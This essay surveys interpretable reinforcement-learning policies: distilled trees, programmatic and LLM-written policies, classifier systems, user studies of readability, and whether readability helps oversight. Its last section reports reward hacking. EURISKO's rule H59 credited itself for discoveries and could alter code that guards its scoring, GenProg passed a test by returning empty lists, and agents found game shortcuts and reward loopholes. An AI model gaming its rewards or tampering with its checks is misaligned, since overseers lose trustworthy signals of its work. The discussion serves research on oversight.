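Checking the tree for Pong took under three seconds per state. For a neural network trained on the same inputs, Reluplex, a leading verification tool of the time, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. Reluplex also measured less precisely. Tree verification was therefore much faster, but this last property means only that small changes in the input leave the action unchanged, not that the action is a good one.

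### A program that drives a car

The student can also be a program instead of a tree. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs that drive a simulated racing car. They supplied a template, or sketch, in which if-then conditions choose among PID controllers, which are standard industrial devices that respond to the current error, the build-up of recent errors and how fast the measurement is changing.

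The search in this work needs a neural network to imitate, although researchers often mention the work alongside methods that learn a readable policy directly. The search tries programs that fit the sketch and adjusts their numbers to bring their actions close to the network's. It then runs the best program for a lap, labels each situation the program encountered with the action the network would take, and searches again.

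One program it found controls the accelerator. In words: if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, aim for an engine-speed reading of 0.44, and otherwise aim for 0.40. The formula for reaching the target is the same in both cases:

acceleration = 3.97 × error + 0.01 × sum of recent errors + 48.79 × recent drop in engine speed

The program uses two of the 29 available sensors. Someone who knows PID control can see what it is meant to achieve, which is rarely possible with a network's weights.

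It was slower than the network, however. These are the lap times on two tracks, with and without parts of the method:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-then conditions | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the neural teacher | 2:07.09 | none finished |
| Program found without the sketch | none finished | none finished |

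The program took 13 per cent longer than the neural network on the easier track and 45 per cent longer on the harder one. Its conditions hardly mattered on the easier track, where a single PID controller did as well as the full program, and the teacher and the sketch mattered far more.

The programs did better than the networks when conditions changed. They finished on all four unfamiliar tracks, while the networks crashed on every one. When the two sensors that the program relies on each had a 50 per cent chance of failing, the program covered 1,976 metres of the easier track before crashing and the network covered 21. The programs also steered more smoothly. Verma and colleagues credit the sketch for this. PID controllers draw on decades of engineering experience, so part of the advantage comes from what people already knew about control. A network restricted to a similar form might share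 that advantage.

### Training the tree itself

Copying always risks losing something, as the toy Pong tree showed. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, avoided copying by growing a tree during Q-learning. The tree starts as a single leaf, with one set of action values shared by all states. The learner estimates how much each possible split would raise the expected reward, and makes a split only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly until the learner makes a split, then resets, so the most useful splits tend to come first. On a small robot-navigation task, this method produced trees that earned higher rewards than those from an earlier tree learner and were about a tenth the size. Roth and colleagues did not compare it with a neural network.

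In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) instead trained trees with the gradient methods used for neural networks. A tree's yes-or-no questions pose the same problem for gradient descent as true-or-false logic rules. Earlier researchers used "soft" trees, which follow both branches to some degree, but then had to convert them into ordinary trees, which could perform much worse.

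Marton and colleagues' system, SYMPOL, acts using a tree of ordinary yes-or-no questions, and treats the questions as smooth functions only when calculating how to adjust the tree. Suppose the tree asks whether the speed is above a threshold of 0.5, and the speed is 0.6. SYMPOL puts the difference of 0.1 through an S-shaped curve, which gives 0.525, and rounds this to 1, meaning yes. Because the rounding would make the gradient zero, SYMPOL ignores it when working out how to change the threshold, and uses the slope of the curve instead, about 0.25. The tree that earns the reward is therefore the same one that people read, so there is no conversion in which anything could be lost.

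Training a tree this way is less stable than training a network, because changing a question near the top redirects everything below it. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience between updates as training proceeds, and by averaging its corrections over more examples. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes. Marton and colleagues report that the trees matched full networks on most of their test tasks and beat them on tasks with categorical inputs. SYMPOL still uses a neural network during training, as a critic that estimates the value of each state. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) argues that the approach can extend to any gradient-based reinforcement-learning method.

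### Programs written by language models

By 2023, a system called Code as Policies had shown that large language models can write robot policies as ordinary code. In more recent systems, the model also revises its program repeatedly based on results. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a typical cycle. The model writes a Python program, automatic checks reject code that doesn't run, the program plays the game, and the results go into the model's next prompt along with the old code. The language model doesn't change, so all the learning is in the successive versions of the program.

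*PolicyEvolve* (2025) applies this idea to multiplayer games. It gives the language model the three best programs so far, with explanations of how they work. The model uses error messages to fix crashes, and keeps revising a program until the program wins more than 60 per cent of its games against a pool of earlier ones. De Jong observed in 1987 that randomly recombining ordinary programs seldom produces anything that runs. A language model largely avoids this problem because its changes usually make sense as code.

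The most striking result comes from *AutoHarness* (2026). Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small and fast Google model, wrote and revised programs for 16 one-player text games, with up to 256 revisions. The finished programs played without any help from the model. These are the average rewards, compared with those of language models that chose every move themselves:

| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Python programs | 0.870 |
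| GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning | 0.844 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 0.635 |

The programs cost almost nothing to run, while the two GPT-5.2 players cost about $640. The programs beat GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning on three games, lost to it on five and tied on eight, so their higher average came from larger margins. The language models had not trained on these games by trial and error, as a network like DQN would, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. Whole programs for two-player games are also much harder to write, because a good player often has to search through the opponent's possible replies.

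*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) treats the same cycle as a possible replacement for standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. The model must write the entire policy, whereas in some earlier work it only filled in the numbers in a human-designed policy.

### Forty thousand distilled policies

Papers that introduce a method tend to test it where it works. Kohler and colleagues give a broader picture because they compared four existing kinds of policy instead of proposing a new one. The four were ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (which can test a weighted sum of several inputs at each split), single weighted sums and small neural networks. The researchers distilled roughly 40,000 of these policies from networks that other people had already trained. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

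The small policies almost always matched their teachers on the simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on the robots and the Atari games. Some relatively readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 input numbers, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal with 17, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. Kohler and colleagues found that the number of inputs best predicted how readable a good policy could be. It mattered most for the time a policy takes to choose an action, which they used to estimate the effort of following one decision.

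No kind of policy was best on every task. Small networks tended to score highest on the simple control tasks, and trees on Atari games. A network offered the best compromise between reward and readability for landing a spacecraft, as did a tree for Pong, where only the simpler policies succeeded. This is possibly because a simple policy is less likely to pick up accidental details of its training examples.

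The tasks' thresholds for success flatter some of these results. Kohler and colleagues counted HalfCheetah as solved at 3,000 points, but good networks score far more than that. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, report the scores of the networks alongside those of trees distilled from them, with up to 1,024 leaves:

| Task | Network | Tree |
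|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees match the networks on the first three tasks but score only about half as much on the last two, which involve running or walking robots. The tree beat the network on LunarLander, but that network was unusually weak.

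A claim of parity therefore depends heavily on the teacher. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues distilled a HalfCheetah tree that scored 4,014, or 96 per cent of its teacher's 4,189. Ringer and Tokic's tree scored about a thousand points more, with roughly a fifth as many nodes, but reached only 56 per cent of its teacher's score because the teacher was so much better. (The simulator has changed between versions, so the scores are only roughly comparable.)

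Ringer and Tokic then tried to shrink their trees. In their most successful method, they counted how often the policy visited each part of the tree, removed the least-used parts and ran the policy again. If the reward fell too far, they restored those parts, since a rarely used branch may prevent a crash. This cut the CartPole tree to six leaves with no loss of reward. A tree for the continuous version of LunarLander went from 1,024 leaves to 32 while its average reward fell from 237 to 206, still above the usual threshold of 200. But the results varied widely between landings, and an intermediate tree with 126 leaves averaged only 164. On most tasks, pruning beyond a certain point made the reward drop sharply.

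### Learning without a neural teacher

The strongest recent result for readable policies is in *Scheduling That Speaks*, which addresses factory scheduling without a neural network. Its policy is a program that uses five summary measures, such as the share of machines that are free, to pick one of five standard scheduling rules. The training system mutates the program's structure, then adjusts the weights in its conditions to produce shorter schedules.

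A neural network trained to choose among the same five rules did worse than the program on all 16 groups of test problems. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the program's schedules were 1.0 per cent longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.1 per cent for the network's. With 100 practice runs, the program beat a network that had 10,000. One reason is that the learner gets its reward only when the whole schedule is finished. The network has to estimate how much each choice contributed, while the program search compares only final results, as the Pittsburgh classifier systems did.

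The readable program won when it and the neural network both had to choose from the same five rules, but it usually lost to neural schedulers that build or improve whole schedules without that limit. The best of these beat the program on 13 of the 16 groups, and the program's three wins were all on large problems. The program also trained separately on every problem it solved, whereas some neural schedulers can handle new problems without further training.

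Evolved programs show a similar limit. *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Vacher, Beuve and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of eight simulated robots in which evolved programs matched or beat deep reinforcement learning when the robot had three or fewer actions to control. With more actions, the networks did better. HalfCheetah has six, one for each joint, and Vacher and colleagues mention a score of 3,622 for their own evolved programs on the ordinary version, far below the 8,898 of Ringer and Tokic's network. Each action needs its own program, and the programs have to work together. A network's actions share most of their weights, which probably makes coordination easier to learn.

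Vacher and colleagues also built an obstacle course for HalfCheetah, with a wall, a low tunnel, a maze, a jump and a staircase. When they trained policies separately on each obstacle, the evolved programs learned all five, although one of the five runs on the stairs failed. SAC, a standard neural method, learned the tunnel quickly but never got over the wall and cleared the jump in only one of five runs. Evolution may have done better here because it tries many different behaviours at once, which helps when the right one looks nothing like ordinary running.

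Combining these skills in one policy was harder. The best single policy came within about a quarter of the specialists' scores on the wall, tunnel and stairs, but reached only 32 per cent on the maze and 16 per cent on the jump. It consists of 36 short formulas. Six choose which group of the other 30 will move the joints, and one of those six is

tan(−0.752 × (obstacle number + angle of the front shin))

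Vacher and colleagues call the policy's decision flow fully interpretable, and anyone with a calculator can follow it. But a reader can't tell from the formula why the tangent of this sum should be a good way to recognise stairs.

### The networks that remain

Most of these readable policies still relied on a neural network somewhere, and all of them relied on people to prepare the task:

| Policy | Network used in training | What people supplied |
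|---|---|---|
| VIPER's Pong tree | teacher | seven measurements of the ball and paddle |
| Racing program | teacher | the sketch and a choice of sensors |
| SYMPOL's trees | critic | a short list of inputs |
| Text-game programs | language model | games already in text form |
| Scheduling program | none | five measures and five scheduling rules |
| Evolved obstacle-course programs | none | joint readings and the number of the next obstacle |

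The scores of trees distilled from neural networks are weak evidence that readable methods can now learn as well as networks. Someone must first train a network that can do the task, and the tree seldom does much better than that network. Using a network only in training doesn't make the tree less readable, and a proof about VIPER's tree holds however the tree was produced.

Networks that stay in use after training are a bigger problem. VIPER's tree matched DQN's perfect score at Pong, but the tree was given the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, whereas DQN worked from the screen image. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent interpretable systems for video games assume access to a deep-learning program that finds the objects on the screen. People can read a rule such as "if the ball is above the paddle, move up", but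 not the process that located the ball. If that program mistakes part of the background for the ball, the rule will send the paddle to the wrong place, and neither reading the rule nor proving properties of it will reveal the error. Tangled program graphs avoided this problem by working from a simplified screen without a network, though their policies could be very large.

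## Could people actually read the rules?

Anyone who knows what the delivery robot's sensors measure can read the rule "1#1 → left". A whole classifier system is harder to read, because it may hold hundreds of rules and several usually match at once. To predict the action, a reader has to work out how the matching rules combine. Few researchers have tested whether people can predict actions from any kind of readable policy. The existing experiments used small trees, lists and programs, so they provide little evidence about populations of rules.

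### When several rules vote

XCS compares actions by averaging the predictions of the matching rules, with fitter rules counting for more. Suppose that partway through training the robot reads 101 (corridor clear, lamp off, battery low) and four rules match:

| Rule | Prediction | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1#1 → left | 300 | 0.4 |
| 10# → left | 150 | 0.2 |
| 1## → right | 500 | 0.2 |
| 1#1 → right | 0 | 0.6 |

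The two averages are

left: (0.4 × 300 + 0.2 × 150) ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) = 250

right: (0.2 × 500 + 0.6 × 0) ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 125

The robot goes left. A reader who looked for the highest prediction or the highest fitness would have guessed wrong, since both belong to rules for going right. The most important rule is arguably "1#1 → right", because its prediction of 0 lowers the average for going right from 500 to 125. An engineer who deleted it as bad advice would make the robot turn right and drive away from its charger.

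Such conflicts fade as training continues, because the fitness of an overgeneral rule like "1## → right" falls to almost zero. But a reader still needs the fitness values to know which rules to ignore. Decision trees and decision lists avoid this problem because an observation follows exactly one path through a tree, and the first matching rule in a list determines the action.

### How many rules there are, and how to remove them

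In the 1990s Wilson ran XCS on the multiplexer puzzle with population limits many times larger than the complete solutions:

| Multiplexer | Rules in a complete solution | Population limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 16 | 400 |
| 11 bits | 32 | 800 |
| 20 bits | 64 | 2,000 |

These limits include duplicates, which XCS stores as a single entry with a count, so there are fewer distinct rules to read. There can still be many. Stein and colleagues' XCS ended with about 410 rules on a real-valued version of the puzzle that 16 rules could solve.

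*Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) explains that learners which score each rule separately, as Holland's did, often keep far more rules than the problem requires. Large populations tend to help with training, so the score of a single rule includes no penalty for them. Systems that breed whole rule sets can include the number of rules in the score. One such system, GAssist, rewards both accuracy and brevity, but penalises sets that get too small.

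XCS can remove some rules during training by subsumption. If "1#1 → left" has proved accurate, the narrower "111 → left" adds nothing, so XCS deletes it and adds one to the count of the general rule.

Compaction removes redundant rules after training. Suppose the robot's population consists of the four rules above plus "##0 → right" and "0## → right", each of which predicts a reward of 1,000. Together they choose the correct action for all eight sensor readings. Compaction could delete "1## → right", then "10# → left", then "1#1 → right", and the remaining three rules would make the same choices. The order matters, because deleting "1#1 → right" first would send the robot the wrong way, so a compaction method must check the choices after each deletion. The three remaining rules are much easier to read than the original six, but they no longer predict what happens if the robot goes right when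 the corridor is clear and the battery is low, a prediction XCS would need to keep learning.

In the early 2000s Wilson applied compaction to rules that XCS had learned from breast-cancer records. He reported substantially smaller rule sets with nearly the same accuracy in cross-validation tests. Heider and colleagues point out that researchers designed most compaction methods purely for classification. In classification, a fixed set of labelled cases can show whether deleting a rule did any harm. In a reinforcement learner, deleting a rule can also change which states the agent visits afterwards, so the only reliable check is to run the whole policy again.

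Heider and colleagues instead designed a system, SupRB, to look for a small rule set from the start. In each of 32 rounds, it evolves four new rules independently, favouring rules that make small errors over a wide range of inputs. A genetic algorithm then picks a subset of all the rules found so far, which number 128 by the end, and scores each subset on both its error and its number of rules. They compared SupRB with XCSF on four data sets that involve predicting a number, such as the strength of a batch of concrete. XCSF had the lower average error on two and SupRB on one. The difference on the fourth was not statistically significant.

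Short rule sets therefore lost little accuracy on these tasks, though none of the tasks involved learning from reward. Each SupRB rule contains a linear formula, and when several rules match, the system still combines their answers in a weighted sum. A rule's weight depends on its error and on how many training examples it matched. Heider and colleagues describe classifier systems as inherently transparent, but they acknowledge that too many rules, complicated conditions or obscure inputs can remove that transparency. Their experiments measured prediction errors and did not test whether anyone understood the models.

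### Digits without a fixed meaning

A short rule set doesn't help much if the reader can't tell what its digits stand for. Richard Belew and Stephanie Forrest discussed this in a 1988 paper on learning and programming in classifier systems, arguing that these systems have a subsymbolic side as well as a symbolic one. In a symbolic program, a token such as "battery low" stands for something a person has in mind, while in a subsymbolic system, such as a neural network, the meaning lies in patterns that nobody chose.

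Whether people can read a classifier system's rules depends on how the rules are written. An engineer who writes them by hand can decide that a certain string of bits stands for a certain concept, and other engineers can look up what it means. When a genetic algorithm writes the rules, it uses whatever strings work, whether or not they stand for a concept people would recognize.

Tags are the clearest case. In the example of Holland's message list, the robot's rules marked their messages to one another with the tag 01. The digits themselves don't refer to the lamp or to memory, and replacing 01 with 10 in every condition and message would not change the robot's behavior. A reader has to work out a learned tag's role from the rules that send it and respond to it, much as Tesauro worked out the roles of hidden units from their connections.

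XCS has no message list, so it avoids this difficulty as long as each input has a name. The difficulty returns when the inputs come from a neural network, as they do in some recent systems.

### Test pilots and evolved manoeuvres

The best-known practical use of a classifier system with expert judges was in air combat. In the 1990s Robert Smith, Bruce Dike and others evolved rules for the X-31, an experimental fighter that could manoeuvre at angles steep enough to stall an ordinary aircraft. The system learned in computer-simulated fights between two aircraft. *Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) reports that it found manoeuvres that used the X-31's special abilities successfully against a conventional fighter.

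The design was closer to Holland's than to XCS, and systems like Holland's often failed on simple mazes, so its success is surprising. The developers attributed it to changes in credit assignment and in how rules encoded actions. It may have mattered more that they did not need the rules to control an aircraft reliably. They only wanted to discover new tactics, and a good manoeuvre is still useful if the population later loses the rules for it.

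Fighter test pilots evaluated the results favourably, but they seem to have judged the fights rather than the rules. Their main criticism was that the opponent always followed the same strategy, which someone could notice without reading the rules. Smith and colleagues don't describe any test of whether a pilot could use the rules to predict what the aircraft would do next.

Experts can learn from a program's behaviour without being able to read the program, as backgammon players did from TD-Gammon. The X-31 project is good evidence that a rule-based learner can discover things experts value, but weak evidence that people could read its rules.

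Smith and colleagues responded to the pilots by letting both aircraft learn. Both developed interesting strategies, but the "Red Queen effect", named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place, made the results harder to evaluate. If two aircraft improve at the same rate, each might keep winning half its fights, and the score would look as if neither had learned anything. Readable rules could help here because a person could compare early and late rules directly, but that person would have to understand the whole population.

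### A cart-pole tree against a simplified network

The experiments that did test readers used other formats. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people three controllers for the cart-pole task: a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network. Participants had to work out what each controller would do in five states of the cart and pole. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 to 7.

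The participants rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished both faster. These differences were statistically significant even with so few people. Silva and colleagues had also simplified the network, reducing its weights to zeros and ones to make the arithmetic less frustrating. When shown the real network afterwards, participants consistently said they would have given up, even though it was tiny, with no hidden layer and no nonlinear steps.

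However, Silva and colleagues reported ratings and times but no accuracy, so the study doesn't establish whether people predicted the tree's actions correctly, since a reader can be quick and confident but still wrong. The tree and the list did come from trained controllers. The tree averaged 499.5 out of 500, and the list averaged 414.

Readable trees did not always perform well. On a lunar-landing task, Silva and colleagues' best "soft" tree earned an average reward of 98, but converting it into an ordinary tree that people could read cut the reward to −88.

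### Better predictions from trees, better ratings for text

*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) measured prediction accuracy in a larger experiment, with 231 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant watched a simulated car on a three-lane highway, then saw four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do after each one. They chose from five answers, including "none of the above", and said how confident they were.

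They then answered the same four questions again, this time with a description of the car's policy. Tambwekar and colleagues had assigned each participant one of four formats:

- a decision tree
- an ordinary written description of that tree
- the same description in simpler language, with indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

All four described the same policy, so differences between the groups reflect the format. Each correct answer added the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, to their score, and each wrong answer subtracted it. The final result was the score with the description minus the score without it. Suppose someone without the description answers all four questions with a confidence of 0.6 and gets two right, for a score of 0. If they then get all four right with the description, with a confidence of 0.8 each time, their score improves by 3.2 on a scale from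 −8 to 8.

People given the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people given the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people given the ordinary text. These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusted for participants' backgrounds. On the improvement score, the tree was ahead of the simplified text by 2.5 points and the program by 1.4.

Participants' opinions contradicted these results. They rated the simplified text more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program the hardest format to use, although it contained the same logic as the tree. One person called the program "functionally useless", and another said it made them second-guess their first answer. Asking people which explanation they like is therefore a poor way to find out which one they understand.

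The best format also depended on the reader. People with little computing experience who were given the simplified text improved about 2.2 points more than those given the tree and about 1.4 points more than those given the program. Trees and programs worked better for more experienced readers. Self-reported preferences for visual or verbal learning made no significant difference.

The outcome shown in the introductory video also affected people's opinions of the explanation. The car reached the finish line in half of the study's conditions and crashed in the other half, though the same policy drove it both times. People who saw it succeed viewed the explanation they later received more favourably, but their predictions were no better.

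This is the strongest of the three studies, but the policy that people read came from a collection of trees handwritten by other online workers, using a form with fifteen boxes, rather than from a reinforcement learner. People who write trees are likely to ask about things that make sense to other people, such as the nearest car. Trees learned from reward can contain odd thresholds and pointless questions, and may be harder to predict.

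### Following a tree without understanding it

Another experiment did use a tree copied from a trained agent. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained a neural network to play Ms. Pac-Man from the screen and distilled it into a decision tree that scored almost exactly the same. They then asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four situations and to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

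The tree doesn't ask about ghosts, pellets or walls. Its inputs are 16 numbers computed by a convolutional network, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these have no clear meaning. Their own example of a decision goes like this:

1. Is feature 13 at most 0.81? It is 6.81, so go right.
2. Is feature 7 at most 1.97? It is 0, so go left.
3. Is feature 11 at most 20.08? It is 11.71, so go left and choose action 7.

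Anyone can follow these steps, so the tree is easily simulatable for a single decision. But a person could answer every question correctly without learning whether Ms. Pac-Man was chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. Qian and colleagues also used a language model to put such decisions into plain English. Its explanation was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs, which only repeats the steps.

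The results are also hard to interpret. Qian and colleagues present the answers as charts and give no accuracy figure in the text. One of the four questions gives values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree tests feature 13 first, so a reader can't start on it. The other three questions have the same problem. Perhaps the tree changed after the experiment. The printed tree is also cut down to three levels, while the reported scores belong to the full tree, so someone who predicts the printed tree's output correctly might still be wrong about the policy that played the game.

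Qian and colleagues also distilled trees for the lunar lander, where each input is a physical quantity. One tree first checks whether the craft's vertical velocity is at most −0.05, which in effect means it is falling. A reader can connect this to the task, since a lander that falls too fast should fire its main engine. That tree kept 82 per cent of its network's reward. It would have made a better test of understanding, but the experiment with people used only Ms. Pac-Man.

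### Which readers, and how many rules?

All of these experiments used small policies. The highway trees had at most fifteen boxes, and the printed Ms. Pac-Man tree is three questions deep. For trees this small, the highway study suggests that people with some computing experience can predict the next action better from a tree with familiar inputs than from a written description. For people without that experience, simple, well-organised text works better. None of the three studies tested a population of voting rules, or a tree with hundreds of nodes like the one VIPER produced for Pong.

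Specialists with more time can probably read larger policies. Silva and colleagues examined a tree that controlled drones tracking a wildfire and noticed that it never used the commands for flying south or east. This made sense because fires in the simulation always spread from southeast to northwest. Participants who only trace single decisions would be unlikely to notice this, because it concerns the whole policy.

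Software can also make the rules easier to read by removing redundant parts. Some of Silva and colleagues' trees contained questions that led to the same action whatever the answer, and many rules in their list for the lunar lander could never apply because earlier rules always took precedence. They removed these parts before printing the policies in the main paper. Removing them doesn't change the behaviour, so a raw count of rules can overstate how much there is to understand.

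Apart from these few studies, most papers on rule-based learners call their policies interpretable because of the format and test only how well the policies perform. Jalaeian-Farimani and colleagues did this for a fuzzy controller with 315 combinations of labels, and Vacher and colleagues did it for 36 evolved formulas. A basic experiment with readers isn't very expensive. Tambwekar and colleagues paid their 231 participants $4 each, or $924 in total.

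## Did readability make the learners safer or easier to oversee?

Being able to predict what a small decision tree will do next helps with safety only if the learner behaves better as a result, or if someone finds a fault and fixes it before it does harm. Readable learners exploited badly designed scores much as other learners do, which suggests that readability did not make them behave better. The evidence that it helps people find and fix faults is mixed, and there is very little evidence from real use.

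### A rule that took credit for discoveries

One of the earliest cases comes from EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University developed from 1976 onwards. It stored its knowledge as if-then rules of thumb, called heuristics, and wrote new ones as it ran. It wasn't strictly a reinforcement learner, but it gave each rule a score of up to 1,000, called its Worth, based on how useful the rule had been.

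In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reports that one of the first rules the program wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising new conjecture. He and his colleagues examined the rule but could not see why it was doing so well until they monitored it closely.

Free-riding rules in Holland's systems also collected credit they hadn't earned, but they did so only by acting at the right moment, while EURISKO's rule H59 altered the records. H59 was hard to stop because EURISKO's rules could change the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. Lenat finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. This protected the scoring from later rules of this kind, which deleting H59 would not have done.

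Another rule recommended deleting every rule that the program had written itself. By luck, this rule was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

Reading the rules did help with routine supervision. While EURISKO was designing fleets for a war game, Lenat reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of computing. He removed rules he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He sometimes caught a flawed rule that would have wasted a lot of time before the program corrected it. The work took 1,300 hours of computing, which suggests about a hundred reviews, all by the person who had built the program. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the result.

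### Why rules don't fix a bad reward

In the war game tournament, each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. EURISKO's fleet won in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the weaknesses it had exploited, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

Many of EURISKO's ideas depended on quirks of the rulebook. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 people and the ship fought on as before. Lenat was happy with such loopholes because he wanted to win the tournament, but they would have been failures in a program meant to design real ships.

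The rule "Put 101 people on a ship that needs 99" is easy to read, but a reader can't tell from the rule alone whether it is a fault, because that depends on what the designer wanted.

The same thing could happen to the delivery robot, which earns 1 for each delivery and 1 for docking with a low battery. Suppose a delivery takes ten minutes, driving in circles beside the charger drains the battery in four, and docking and recharging take another two. The robot can then earn 10 an hour by circling and docking, compared with about 6 from deliveries. It will learn a rule such as "##0 → circle", which means "drive in circles whenever the battery isn't low". Accuracy-based fitness won't remove this rule, because the rule's prediction of reward is correct. An engineer who reads the rule will see the problem at once, but the learner will still follow it because circling earns more reward.

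*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs and simulated organisms subverted their intentions or exposed bugs they didn't know about. Some evolved programs are ordinary source code. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, once made a sorting program always return an empty list, which passed because the test checked only whether anything in the output was out of order.

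### The Pong player that watched its opponent

A more recent experiment tested whether people could find and correct such faults. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built players for Atari games called SCoBots. They work in stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour.
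2. Fixed functions calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns from reward to choose actions, using these properties and relations as its inputs.
4. VIPER copies the network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

The questions in the tree are therefore about things a player would recognise. In a skiing game, for example, one tree turns the skier right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

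In Pong, the SCoBot averaged 17.2 points, more than the human tester's 14.6. But its decision tree was comparing the height of its own paddle with the height of the opponent's, and largely ignoring the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, and that the heights of the two had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

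This is a shortcut that works only while the opponent keeps following the ball. To test it, the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it playing. The SCoBots' scores fell to about the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary deep networks trained on the screen image.

The networks' failure was a surprise because earlier explanations of their play had looked sensible. Researchers had made importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that affect a decision, and these marked both paddles and the ball but didn't show how the network used each object. A network may also fail just because a picture looks unfamiliar. The test is therefore weaker evidence of the exact shortcut in the networks than in the tree, where readers can see the question about the opponent's paddle.

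This is the strongest case so far of reading a policy to find a fault that its scores didn't show. Cliff and Ross read their rules only after ZCS had failed, but these agents were winning when their policies were read. Pong had been a standard test for a decade, yet Delfosse and colleagues describe the problem as previously unknown. The hidden-paddle test could have exposed it without a tree, but nobody had a reason to run that test before reading the tree.

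### What the repair required

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent's paddle from the list of objects the agent could use. The resulting agent scored 17.5. It could also play when the paddle was hidden, because it had learned to return steep shots that are hard to catch.

This repair changed the inputs, not the finished tree. Deleting the tree's questions about the opponent would have left the agent with little basis for its moves. The small neural network inside the system used the same list of objects, so the same repair would have worked without a tree, but the tree was valuable because it showed which object to remove.

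Such corrections can also lower performance. In Boxing, the SCoBot scored 97.1 with all its information, but only 69.0 after the researchers removed what they considered unimportant.

Faults in the reward had to be fixed differently. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her child, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Both the deep networks and the unguided SCoBots collected points without completing the level. An extra reward for moving towards the child solved the problem.

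Delfosse and colleagues needed two attempts to design an extra reward for Skiing. The game penalises the skier for time at every step, but rewards passing between pairs of flags only at the end. They first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. The first reward had a loophole even though it was made from readable quantities, and its designers had to see how the agent behaved before they closed it.

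These are the average scores on all nine games:

| Game | Deep network | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
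| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The guided SCoBots beat the deep networks on seven games, lost slightly on Freeway and lost clearly on Boxing, so the paper's claim that they were at least on par everywhere is slightly overstated. The comparison also favours SCoBots because they had extra rewards on Kangaroo and Skiing that the networks didn't get. The networks were weak too, since Delfosse and colleagues trained every agent for only 20 million frames on a version of the games that sometimes repeats the player's last action. On an older version without these repeats, the same kind of network scored 13,297 on Kangaroo and 10,433 on Asterix.

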